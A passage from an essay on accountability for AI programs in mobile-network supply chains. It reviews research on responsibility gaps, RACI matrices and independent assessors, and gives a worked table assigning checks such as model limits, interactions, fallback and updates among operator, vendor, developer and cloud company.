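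Widder and Nafus attribute this partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that engineers can work on without knowing how the other parts work. Modularity lets an operator run one company's program on another's equipment, but it also encourages the program's developer to treat everything outside the program as someone else's concern. The interviews show how some engineers think, but the sample was too small and informal to establish how common the attitude is.

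Engineers would still lack information even if they were more conscientious. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see along its supply chain. A company generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps their suppliers and customers, but often nobody further away. Assessing a risk requires knowing both how the AI was made and how people use it, and in many cases no company knows enough about both.

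Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk management is arguably unsuitable for such supply chains. That seems too pessimistic for a mobile network, where the operator knows its main suppliers and can require information from many of them. It is harder for the operator to see past those suppliers, for example when a developer builds an agent on another company's language model.

Later work describes similar problems. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine kinds of condition that prevent anyone from being accountable, including the division of work across companies.

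The evidence is still limited. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) found that the research it reviewed had paid relatively little attention to supply chains, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes documentation of the relationships between companies as underdeveloped. These studies make it plausible that important checks are missed, but they don't measure how often. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) suggests audits in which the parties combine their expertise to study how components interact. Such audits would address missed checks more directly than asking each engineer to think harder about harm.

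### Responsibility matrices

A responsibility matrix is a table of tasks and each party's role in them. The common RACI version uses four labels: "responsible" for the party that does the work, "accountable" for the party that answers for it, "consulted" and "informed". Each task normally has only one accountable party. For the switching loop, a laboratory might be responsible for testing the programs together, the operator accountable, the two developers consulted and the vendor informed. Readers of such a table can easily spot a task with no accountable party, but they can easily miss a task that nobody thought to list.

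*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an assessment method built around a responsibility matrix. The matrix covers six groups, from an organisation's leaders to the people its AI affects, and the stages of a system's life from the first business case to monitoring in use. It helps outside assessors decide whom to question about each stage. The assessors also collect data, code and documents, rate both the process and its results, and recommend improvements. One of the four possible overall grades is "inadequate access", so a company can't earn a good grade by withholding evidence.

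The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already withdrawn. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. The firm had built its tool under pressure to be seen using AI, without properly consulting its intended users. Staff turnover had left gaps in knowledge about both systems.

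Six experts then heard a ten-minute presentation of the method and mostly judged it clear and comprehensive. This is weak evidence that the method works, because the researchers applied it themselves, didn't collect data on the systems' performance, and didn't test whether their recommendations led to improvements.

Several people in the trial had more than one role, as Verizon and Ericsson do, so a table of roles may not show when a company is checking its own work. Some experts also wanted to add an "integrator" role for companies that use other firms' models. The method lists system integrators among the deployers, but integration needs its own entry because it is the task most likely to be overlooked in a network.

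### The case for independent assessors

Kim and colleagues prefer outside assessors because they have fewer conflicts of interest. In a network, the developers of the energy saver and the load balancer could each give an assessor their thresholds, and the assessor could report the conflict between the thresholds and suggest a safe range for each program. An assessor could also confirm that companies had done the checks their contracts require.

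One of the six experts could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for such an assessment, because internal teams know the business and the system better. Others warned that assessors might differ in skill and judgement. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that companies currently have too little incentive to take part and may treat an assessment as a show of compliance. They suggest studying whether regular publication of the reports would help. (The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the research.)

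An assessor that depends on a vendor for its fees has a reason to please that vendor. It would be better for the companies to pay into a common fund and let the host of a shared laboratory choose the assessor. Even then, the assessor should not be the only party responsible for a check, because it can't stop the operator from using a program that failed.

### A worked allocation

Suppose an operator buys a handover program from an AI developer and runs it on another company's base stations, with the model on a cloud company's server. In the table below, the answerable party has to show the other companies that a check was done and was good enough. The operator still answers to its customers for the whole service.

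Each company checks the parts it knows and controls, and the operator is responsible for checks that involve several companies. Load has two rows because different companies control the load on the server and the load on the radio network.

| Check | Who does it | Who answers for it | Required evidence | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model limits | AI developer | AI developer | Error rates at quiet and busy times and at different train speeds; answer times with different shares of the processor | Only how much detail to disclose |
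| Equipment response | Equipment vendor | Equipment vendor | Execution times with up to 300 phones in a cell; the response to late, repeated and invalid instructions | Little |
| Interactions | Independent laboratory | Operator | Joint tests with other programs that affect the same cells, across the full range of loads | **Yes** |
| Server load | Cloud company | Cloud company | Records of the model's share of the processor, including while other customers' jobs run | **Yes** |
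| Radio load | Operator | Operator | Number of phones in each cell; alarms that trigger before the limit | Little |
| Fallback | Operator and vendor | Operator | Regular trials in different cells, including some with an overloaded server | **Yes**, over who may order a fallback |
| Updates | Company making the change | The same company | Advance notice, repeated tests, a list of affected assumptions and a saved earlier version | **Yes**, over who pays for other companies' retests |
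| Logs | Every company | Operator | An exercise that traces randomly chosen decisions through all the logs | **Yes**, over access |

The most important dispute is over who should be responsible for interactions between programs. It should usually be the operator, because it chooses which programs to combine. The operator could reasonably object that it can't inspect the programs, so the developers would have to supply working copies for the laboratory. If a vendor sells several programs as a package or approves them for its platform, the vendor should be responsible instead, because it probably knows and controls that combination.

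Knowledge, control and cost are all reasons to make the cloud company responsible for server load, but the operator may lack the bargaining power to require it. Cobbe and colleagues note that providers of AI services use standard contracts, at least for smaller customers. If the cloud company won't guarantee half the processor, the operator has to take responsibility for server load itself, perhaps by running the model on its own server.

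For the fallback, the operator could let the vendor's controller act within narrow limits and keep larger decisions for itself. Nanjundappa suggests similar limits for agents, such as letting an agent act only on a particular slice of the network or only restart a particular function, so that a bad action can't spread.

The company that makes an update should normally pay for the retests it causes. Otherwise, a developer might release an update that is worth less to it than the retests cost the vendor. Urgent security fixes may need an exception, because the charge would give developers a reason to delay them.

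An independent assessor could protect developers' secrets in the logs by running the tracing exercise and telling the operator only whether the records matched. After a real failure, the operator would need the right to see the relevant log entries.

If the operator used the same allocation for its energy saver and load balancer, it would be easier to decide who was responsible for a switching loop. If the laboratory had never tested loads between 80 and 95 per cent, the operator would be responsible for the missing test, though it might have a claim against the laboratory. The energy saver's developer would be responsible if it had reported a limit of 75 per cent when the real limit was 95, or if the limit had been 75 during the test and the developer later raised it without notice. A replay of the incident could look the same in all three cases.

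The companies also need to agree on who is responsible by default for checks they forgot to list, such as testing what happens when the server site runs short of electricity. The operator is the best choice because it can delay the launch until another company accepts the task. Being responsible by default would also give the operator a reason to look for missing checks before customers discover them.
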